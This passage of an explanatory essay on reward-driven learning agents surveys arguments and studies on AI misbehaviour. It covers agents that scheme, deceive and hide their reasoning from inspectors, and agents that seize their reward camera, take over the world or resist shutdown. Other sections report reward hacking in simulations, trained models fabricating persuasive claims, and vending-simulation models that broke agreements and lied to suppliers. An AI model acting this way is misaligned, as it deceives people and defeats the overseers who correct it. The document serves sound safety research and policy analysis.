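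He compares the arrangement to addicting someone to a drug that only you can make, which works until the addict can take the drug from you. An agent could therefore be honest and very profitable as long as people controlled the button, even if no one had solved alignment.

The commenter's point is stronger for work whose faults stay hidden. Byrnes agrees about one important case, alignment research. An agent rewarded for convincing researchers would learn to produce convincing arguments, and the field's long-running disagreements show that intelligent people often accept wrong ones. If he is right, the reward button would give companies profitable agents but not the safety research they need before those agents become able to seize the button.

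### A normal engineering problem?

A third commenter tried to state the best reply on Silver's behalf, which is that alignment is a real problem and the essay's sketch doesn't solve it, but researchers will have time to improve the sketch before any agent can do irreparable damage. Silver said something close to this in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that the problem needs an enormous amount of research and that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers."

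The two sides therefore agree more about what is currently known than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree about how long trial and error will keep working and what to do in the meantime. Byrnes points out that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. If it doesn't, he says, the research programme can only end in "a recipe for summoning demons". He wants Silver to publish pseudocode for a reward function so that others can look for flaws, or to say that the problem is unsolved.

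Sutton replied to the post on X by 25 April, and Byrnes answered him there. In his talks, Sutton has mostly challenged people's reasons for worrying. In one, he asked whether AIs that "don't even exist yet" could be threatening anyone, or whether people were projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes responds that the essay itself predicts the abilities of agents that don't exist by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can predict their motives the same way.

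Byrnes also disputes Sutton's hope that AIs would choose to cooperate. Europeans could have profited from trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. But working adults could take their retired parents' property and don't want to. Cooperation between unequal parties depends on what the stronger one cares about, and Byrnes thinks developers should try to influence what AIs care about.

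Sutton said in the talk that the Shanghai government reported that some organisations stoke fear of AI for their own benefit. That could be true without any of the five steps being wrong.

### The 2026 version: imitation or ruthlessness

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument to any artificial superintelligence (ASI), including systems developed from language models. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes sees only two workable explanations for its success. Either it imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism.

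An agent trained to imitate people also picks up their manners. Byrnes argues that search, by contrast, makes an agent pursue even harmless goals ruthlessly, so that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". This can happen even when the reward has no loophole. In *Steve Byrnes’s Shortform*, he notes that if the average user enjoys flattery, a model trained on user reactions isn't hacking its reward when it flatters people.

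He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences, they would have to keep good ideas and discard bad ones. With no human to tell them which is which, they would need some objective to judge ideas by. As the models kept learning from that objective, what they had absorbed from human text would influence them less and less.

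Commenters disputed this argument on several points. One thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing to train it on character throughout. Another objection was that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes asked where the training data for all those updates would come from, and said that many people who focus on language models assume somebody will solve continual learning without thinking very hard about how. Neither side had experimental evidence.

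Another commenter argued from evolution that a person who only pretended to care about friends would do badly, because people are good at spotting pretence, and that developers can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect each other. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently intelligent schemer can copy whatever an honest agent would do for as long as honesty benefits it. He added that if developers found signs of scheming inside the network and trained against them, they might only teach the agent to hide its thoughts better. His reply is weaker if developers inspect the network only to check the agent and never to train it, although they would still need to know what to do with an agent that failed the check.

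The claim that there are only two explanations has little support. When a commenter questioned it, Byrnes replied that he would probably have heard of people working on another route to superintelligence if one existed. The two can also be combined, as they are in any language model with RL added. People pursue long-term goals, yet most people aren't ruthless, so search alone doesn't determine what an agent will be like.

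Byrnes accepts this last point, which makes him more hopeful than some of his allies. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that the problem is easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist, believes. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through drives that shaped what each person learned to want, whereas programmers will write an AI's drives themselves. Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it achieves things as well as about the outcome, just as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. By "default" he means what happens if nobody invents a new technique, and he thinks a suitable technique probably exists.

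When Byrnes was asked what would change his mind, he named three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI using only RL from a random starting point and the AI wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed benign after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if RL produced results that the pretrained model had essentially no chance of reaching.

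Ineffable Intelligence plans to build almost exactly the first of these. But good behaviour from its agent wouldn't settle whether Byrnes is right, because he expects a capable and indifferent agent to behave well while people are watching. Researchers would have to find out why the agent behaved well, or see what it did when it believed it could behave worse without being caught.

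## The case against building long-term reward maximisers at all

Byrnes thinks somebody may still invent a reward function that makes a long-term planner safe, but Michael Cohen thinks a better reward function would not remove the main danger. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent has reason to seize control of its reward even when the reward measures exactly what people care about.

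The worry that agents would tamper with their reward predates the 2022 paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score, and that an agent rewarded by a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical RL agents, included a grid world with one special tile. An agent that stepped on it could rewrite its own sensors and replace every reward with a number around 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by playing as intended. A programmer had put that tile there, whereas the 2022 paper tries to show why an agent would look for a similar way to control its reward in the real world.

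### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. A bad metric therefore can't be the cause of any failure that follows.

To choose actions well, the agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. These numbers have always been the same, so the agent's past data fit both explanations equally well.

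The agent can distinguish the two explanations with an experiment. It slips a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera and receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the explanation that its reward is the number on the box. Any other experiment of this kind would end the same way, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne generalise this by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. People send a high reward to tell the agent that something in the world is good, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can refute this.

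From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep the camera reading 1 forever. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". It would benefit even from cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, and nothing in its goal discourages it from using the energy to do so, although people need some of that energy to grow food.

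For the health agent, the user's watch plays the role of the camera. A more accurate watch would make recorded sleep match real sleep more closely, which would make it even harder for the agent to tell from past data which of the two brings reward. Silver and Sutton's scheme has the same problem, since the agent learns of the user's satisfaction only through reports. Since a better-specified reward doesn't prevent tampering (often called wireheading), *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls for systems in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

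Teaching the agent that tampered readings don't count may not work. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, a host suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent to ignore the result. Cohen replied that if people cancel such rewards by pressing a button, the agent can conclude that reward follows the camera whenever nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is a little more complicated than one in which reward always follows the camera, but it still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen said he would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications would make an agent reject the explanation.

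### What the argument assumes

Cohen set out six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever that is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
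5. Some course of action open to it would let it take control of its reward and keep it, which in practice means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some invented numbers show how the agent comes to have a motive. Let the figures stand for all the future reward that the agent expects from each plan:

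| Plan | If reward follows the camera | If reward follows the box |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | 60 | 60 |
| Taking over the camera | 100 | 0 |

An agent that gives each explanation a probability of one half expects a reward of 50 from taking over the camera, so useful work, which yields 60, has the higher expected reward. If the agent runs the paper test first, half the time it will learn that taking over the camera yields 100, and otherwise it will go back to work for 60, so its expected reward is 80. The test is worth 20, and a rational agent will run it if doing so gives up less reward than that. If p is the probability of the camera explanation, the test is worth 40 × p for p up to 0.6.

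If p is one in a million, the test isn't worth running even if it sacrifices very little reward, so the argument can fail. Cohen thinks this is true of a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer rewards me when it judges that I have won." But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job already needs most of that complexity. The argument is also weaker for an agent that counts only its next few rewards, because the figures in its table are much smaller while the test sacrifices as much reward as before.

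The agents Silver and Sutton propose fit these assumptions unusually well, because they would have to model the physical world and plan over months or years.

Doing without rational planning is easier than it sounds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible explanation predicts. In the table, useful work then scores 60 and taking over the camera scores 0, so the agent keeps working and never runs the test. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had to design this property deliberately, and that ordinary progress in RL would probably produce agents without it. A pessimistic agent would also avoid many of the unfamiliar plans that make learning from experience attractive.

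A motive to tamper leads to catastrophe only if the agent also has the opportunity, and the argument relies on its last two assumptions to show that it would. Cohen expects an agent that can't take over to behave well, since people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. Even if the agent could simply write a high number into its own memory, it would still have to stop people from switching it off the next day. When the interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is hard. How hard it would be for a machine depends on the world's defences, and can't be worked out from a theory of RL.

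He also does not expect other AI systems to provide the defence. If the guards are themselves reward maximisers, a stronger agent can offer to set all their rewards to the maximum if they do nothing. People could never match that offer. The offer would not work on guards that imitate humans, because they are not trying to maximise reward.

### Which systems the *Science* authors would forbid

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, turned this reasoning into a policy proposal. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI, were co-authors. The paper proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", placing strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory.

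A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Long-horizon RL agents are the main example in current research. The case against building such agents also applies when the goal isn't reward, because people could obstruct almost any long-term goal by switching the agent off.

The ban would apply only to agents capable of escaping human control. An AI fitness coach that plans over months would remain legal if it were too weak to escape. Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to reach superintelligence through RL, is trying to build almost exactly the kind of agent the ban would prohibit.

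Regulators could not find the dangerous agents by testing them. An agent that gets a real chance to escape during a test may take it. If the chance is fake and the agent notices, it has a strong reason to behave well until somebody deploys it. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that researchers could spend several years publishing hundreds of papers showing that such tests work, and all of them would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised a test.

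Cohen would rely on indirect signs instead. Experts would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape, and estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. Developers could then build anything safely below that threshold. He was vague about where it lies, giving figures from "10 to the 20 something" to perhaps "10 to the 30 something" operations. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt at any size, because he thinks even an excellent imitator will do only what a human might have done. For other countries, he suggested treaties with verification, or else restricting their access to hardware.

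Cohen accepts that such a law would stop some harmless systems, and says that governments should relax it as the science improves. Two other difficulties have grown since he spoke. He described the chatbots of 2024 as an "unholy hybrid", because they were technically reinforcement learners but owed most of their strength to imitating human text. RL now accounts for much more of what these models can do, so a law that exempts imitators would have to specify how much RL training disqualifies a model. A threshold based on training compute is also poorly suited to an agent that keeps learning after release, since the agent may be well below the threshold when a regulator checks it and exceed it later. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously, which regulators could at least continue to do after release.

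Bengio has since questioned agents more generally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, warns that an AI with human-like agency could also deceive as humans do, and that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour. He proposes building AI that explains the world without acting in it. According to his page on the website of LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, Cohen mostly looks for agent designs that violate his own assumptions, "with some success".

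### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

All of this assumes that a capable RL agent tries to get reward. The safety researcher Alex Turner disputed that in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In most RL systems, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent's network, so that whatever the agent just did becomes more likely. The agent may never observe the number. Reward shapes the agent's habits, but it does not necessarily make the agent care about reward. For example, a health agent that earns reward when its user takes evening walks becomes more inclined to suggest them. If it has never edited the sleep log, no reward has ever strengthened a habit of editing it.

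One of the Hear This Idea hosts used dogs to explain the difference. A trainer who hands out treats gets a dog that wants treats and may raid the cupboard for them. A breeder who picks the best of ten puppies in each litter also gets dogs that do the trick, but those dogs don't know they are being selected.

Cohen's answer begins with an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't do well from habit alone, because each game rewards something different. It has to look at something, such as the score, to learn what to do. Whatever it looks at is physical, so the agent can interfere with it. Cohen says it makes little difference whether we call this "reward". He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward "without trying".

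Evolution seems to be a counterexample to his argument, since it selected people for leaving descendants and most people don't try to leave as many as possible. He replies that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to change human instincts. An RL system with a good model of the world could simulate the equivalent of a sperm bank and train the agent to exploit it before one existed.

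Turner's point is strongest for an agent that finishes learning before release and receives no rewards afterwards. An experience-driven agent keeps receiving rewards, and under Silver and Sutton's scheme the user can change what earns them, so the agent has to keep working out what it is being rewarded for. This favours Cohen's argument. But Cohen accepts that a strong enough bias towards the intended explanation would prevent tampering, and years of being rewarded for real improvements in people's health might create that bias. The agent would then have to keep the bias as it went on learning.

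An agent that doesn't care about reward can still have the motive Byrnes describes for resisting retraining, so Turner's reply is also less reassuring than it may seem.

### When training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, treats the dispute as a question about training conditions. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, across many tasks, and acts on that reasoning. The opposite extreme would be a model that had memorised a good action for every situation in training. Both could get perfect scores, so the post uses a toy mathematical model to examine which kind of behaviour RL would strengthen.

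In this model, every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. Each approach starts with a certain level of skill and improves faster the more the system uses it. The author compares the result to replicator dynamics, the mathematics of competing types in a population. For two types, its basic equation is:

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (score with reward-seeking − score without)

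Here p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking. Suppose p is 1 percent, and reward-seeking attempts score 0.8 on average while the others score 0.5. Then p grows slowly, at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003, while the ordinary approach gets 99 percent of the practice. Reward-seeking stops spreading if the ordinary approach's score reaches 0.8 while p is still small, but takes over if the ordinary approach improves too slowly.

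Training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking over task-specific tricks, because a trick learned in one game may be useless in the next, where a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still help. In the toy model, reward-seeking dominates above a critical number of training environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher that number, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Making reward-seeking rare before RL begins would therefore delay the problem, but enough variety in training would bring it back. Agents that learn from the open world would meet more variety than any current training programme provides.

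The result depends on two assumptions, that reward-seeking improves scores on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The pattern held when the author simulated environments that varied in difficulty and similarity, but only with both assumptions in place. The author calls several of the model's other assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a reward-seeker with the same task. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn a skill. If a reward-seeker has to master each task anyway, thinking about the grader is extra work, and nothing in training would favour it.

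So far there is little evidence from real systems to check this against. The author says that reward-seeking reasoning has appeared in practice without anyone intending it, and cites cases from an earlier paper they worked on about scheming. These cases show that it can happen, but not how often it does or whether variety in training caused it. The author suggests training small language models in which researchers can set the advantage of reward-seeking, then checking whether it spreads as the equations predict.

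A model's starting point may matter as much as the variety. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model ends up with can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Developers could therefore have some influence through the training before RL. An agent that learned everything from RL, as Ineffable Intelligence intends, would have no earlier training for them to shape.

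Another commenter on *Physics of RL* asked whether its two kinds of agent correspond to bad and good outcomes. The author replied that they don't, because a reward-seeking health agent could well give helpful advice, for instance if it considered what a good judge would reward. An agent that forces its user to exercise, as in Byrnes's example, may never have thought about its reward.

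## Whether real-world metrics stay good targets when an agent optimises them

Byrnes and Cohen worry most about agents that could overpower people. A much weaker agent can still do harm if the number it maximises differs from what people wanted. Silver and Sutton list about two dozen quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, sales, likes, exam results, income and health metrics. All of them are informative in ordinary life. Rising profits usually mean that a company has pleased its customers, and good exam results usually mean that a pupil has learned something. But people have limited effort and ingenuity to put into raising these numbers, and a good learning agent might have far more of both.

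The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", that is, once someone uses it to steer behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the remark to explain how optimisation magnifies small differences between what we say we want and what we really want. Researchers now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that any measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people target it.

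### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind comes from chance error. No measure matches its goal exactly, so picking the highest score also selects for errors that raised the score. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who play badly. Likewise, when the health agent picks the plan with the best sleep score, part of that score probably comes from the watch overcounting sleep.

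Extremal failure happens when a measure tracks the goal over the range people have observed but not outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Among typical users, a lower resting heart rate goes with better fitness, but a rate of 30 in someone who never exercises is a reason to see a doctor. *Embedded Agency* considers this failure harder to anticipate than chance error, because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply.

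An agent can also make a measure less informative by changing what causes it to rise. People who feel well tend to walk more, so step counts track health. If the agent talks an ill user into walking more, the count rises but the user is still ill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chat models, where informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

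Adversarial failure is the deliberate gaming of a measure by someone whose aims differ from those of whoever chose it. The usual example is a story about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A better-documented example comes from American universities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a 2001 Wall Street Journal article reporting that universities were rejecting their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and boost their ratings. A university that rejects strong applicants who would probably have gone elsewhere lowers its admission rate and raises the share of admitted students who enrol, without falsifying any figures or changing its teaching.

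A more accurate watch would reduce chance error, but it wouldn't help the ill user on a long walk, and it wouldn't have stopped the universities.

### How much of a high score is real

Chance error is the easiest of the four to calculate. Let G be the true benefit of a plan and E the error in measuring it, so that the agent sees the score M = G + E. Suppose G and E are independent and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, both centred on zero, where zero stands for an average plan. Then:

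expected G, given M = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E))

For normal quantities, the best prediction of the benefit G from the metric M is a straight line with slope cov(G, M)/var(M). Because the error is independent of G, cov(G, M) equals var(G), and var(M) is var(G) plus the variance of the error.

Suppose a fitness agent can recommend plans whose true benefits have a variance of 1. Steps are a poor guide to fitness, so suppose the error in the step score has a variance of 3. A plan's expected benefit is then 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of its step score, so a plan that scores 8 has an expected benefit of only 2. Suppose the agent also scores sleep and heart rate, on the same scale and with the same error variance. If the three errors are independent, averaging the three scores cuts the error variance to 1 and raises the fraction to a half.

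The agent will recommend whichever plan scores highest:

| Reward | Plans considered | Score of the best plan | Its expected true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Average of all three | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of all three | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The user is always worse off than the score suggests, and the shortfall grows as the agent searches harder. But the true benefit grows too, so under these assumptions the measure is still worth optimising. The figures also support Silver and Sutton's idea of combining several signals, though this only works if the signals' errors are independent. A loose watch would distort step, sleep and heart-rate readings together, and averaging them wouldn't remove the shared error.

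An agent that knows the formula can use it to discount its scores. This corrects its expectations, but if it halves every score, the same plan still scores highest. Discounting changes the agent's choice only when it trusts some plans' scores less than others and discounts those more.

### When rare errors are enormous

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can remove the whole gain from optimisation.

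Suppose the agent accepts only plans that score above some threshold. In the two cases below, a plan's true benefit is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error in the score is also normal with a variance of 1 in the first case, and in the second it exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold | Average true benefit, normal error | Average true benefit, heavy-tailed error |
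|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |

With normally distributed error, only about one plan in a trillion scores above 10, which requires both a large benefit and a large error. With heavy-tailed error, about one plan in a thousand scores above 10, almost always because of a single huge error, so the true benefit of these plans is barely above average. Raising the threshold selects even more strongly for error.

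The theorem requires the benefit and the error to be independent and the average benefit to be finite. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, and the benefit's tail must be sufficiently lighter than the error's. Under these conditions, the average benefit of the accepted plans falls back to the average over all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tails instead shrink faster than any exponential, and the benefit is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the average benefit of the accepted plans grows without limit.

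Kwa and colleagues also find that the penalty chat-model developers use to keep a model close to its starting point doesn't reliably help with heavy-tailed errors. A model can behave as before almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an output with a huge error in its reward. An error of a thousand once in a thousand attempts adds an average of 1 to the reward, as does an error of a million once in a million. The penalty approaches zero as these outputs become rarer, even if the average gain stays the same. The theorem shows that such policies exist, though training might not find them.

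When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, they mostly found light tails, so this problem may not affect chat models much. It is more worrying for some of the rewards Silver and Sutton list. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and likes probably are too, since a few posts collect most of them. A bounded reward, such as hours of sleep in a night, can't cause the problem. An engineer could also cap the rewards for profits and losses, but a trading agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

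Light tails don't guarantee safety if the error depends on the benefit. In one of the paper's examples, the error is normal for mediocre options and zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then all belong to mediocre options, and the gain vanishes again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal determines which form applies. An engineer choosing a reward would therefore need to know how its error behaves in the rarest cases, where there is the least data.

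### When two rewards cannot be gamed against each other

Skalse and colleagues ask whether an imperfect reward could be safe however hard an agent optimises it. They imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't increase its reward in a way that leaves the owner worse off. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

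Their definition compares pairs of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never increases the value under one function while decreasing it under the other. A reward function is non-trivial on the set if it doesn't assign the same value to every policy in it, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. The main theorem shows that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and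 non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities of its actions.

The set of all policies that choose actions using only the current state meets this condition. The set of those whose return is within a small margin of the best also meets it, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. An imperfect reward can therefore be safe in this sense only if it ranks all these policies exactly as the true reward does, or ranks none of them above another.

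An agent's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one fixed direction in which changing these frequencies raises the return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

The theorem did not apply to the cleaning robot because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If it can instead clean a room with some probability, the previously safe reward is no longer safe. Always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the robot earns more from the plan that is worth less to the owner.

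Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe imperfect reward exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. A health agent restricted to ten fixed exercise plans could have such a reward, though someone would still have to find it. The first theorem applies to an agent that keeps inventing new plans, as Silver and Sutton want agents to do.

The paper acknowledges that this standard is strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if they conflict only on policies that no agent would ever find. A dishwashing robot would do a lot of good and earn little reward if it solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but it won't discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often agents will do worse as they earn more reward.

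### Simulated traffic, epidemics and diabetes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic attempt to test whether metrics stay good targets when agents optimise them. They built nine imperfect rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. They varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of up to 10,000 in some environments. In some cases they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. With five of the nine rewards, agents with larger networks scored worse on the true reward.

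In the traffic simulation, the true aim was mainly to keep journeys short, and one of the imperfect rewards was average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto a busy motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

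The other cases are less clear-cut. In a simulated COVID epidemic, the reward covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resist restrictions when they see little illness around them, but many health officials would welcome the result.

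In the diabetes simulation, the agent gave insulin to reduce health risk, while the "true" reward measured the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin, at $0.32 a unit, that the insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each. Whether health risk or cost is the wrong target depends on the patient, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used a diabetes simulation with the roles reversed, in which health was the true aim and saving money on insulin was the flawed reward.

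Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to worse results. The other five measured something different or covered too small an area, and four of those led to worse results. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern matters for Silver and Sutton's scheme because user feedback can change the weight on sleep fairly easily but can't put weight on something that no sensor records.

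The reward and the true aim were positively correlated in most of these cases, including ones that went wrong, so checking the correlation beforehand could have reassured a developer. In four of the five failures, the true result dropped suddenly at some network size, with little sign of this in smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

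These experiments used small networks in simulators, and stronger agents didn't always do worse. In an Atari game where agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and earned more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

### Language models that compete for customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested three rewards closer to those on Silver and Sutton's list. They trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 source texts for training and 1,024 others for testing.

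For each source text, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of them chose, along with the reasoning that had produced it. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models had been prompted to stay truthful, and GPT-4o then checked their messages for false or harmful content.

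The second method gave these results, with the gain measured in percentage points of head-to-head contests against the untrained model:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
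| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised its soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also became more common in both models. Nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse, and the exception was disinformation in Llama's posts.

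Most messages still had none of these faults, and the effect depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The persuasion also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't test whether these people would have minded the false claims.

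The audience in these experiments chose a product without receiving it. Sales and likes are measurable events, but they can record the kind of advance judgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. A buyer who found that the case contained no silicone might return it, and subtracting returns from the reward would weaken the incentive to lie. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might also penalise fabrication. Returns and fact-checking help more with watch cases than with campaign promises, and users of social platforms have long kept clicking on things they later regret.

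### Profit by instruction

Language models can also pursue a metric because somebody tells them to, without any training on it. The safety company Andon Labs tests this with a simulated vending-machine business, in which a model orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money.

Early models were too erratic to be ruthless. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its vending machine, sent urgent emails about a system failure to nonexistent executives, declared the business closed and then objected to further fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

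In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing simulated vending machines on the same busy street in San Francisco. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers.

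The balance recorded the simulated money correctly, but the models raised it at the expense of rivals and suppliers, and customers would have lost out too if the price agreements had held. The models weren't learning from the balance, so the result shows what they would already do for profit. Training on the balance would reinforce whatever raised it, including any lies that worked. The businesses were simulated, so the models might treat real suppliers better, particularly if they had realised that nobody was being hurt.

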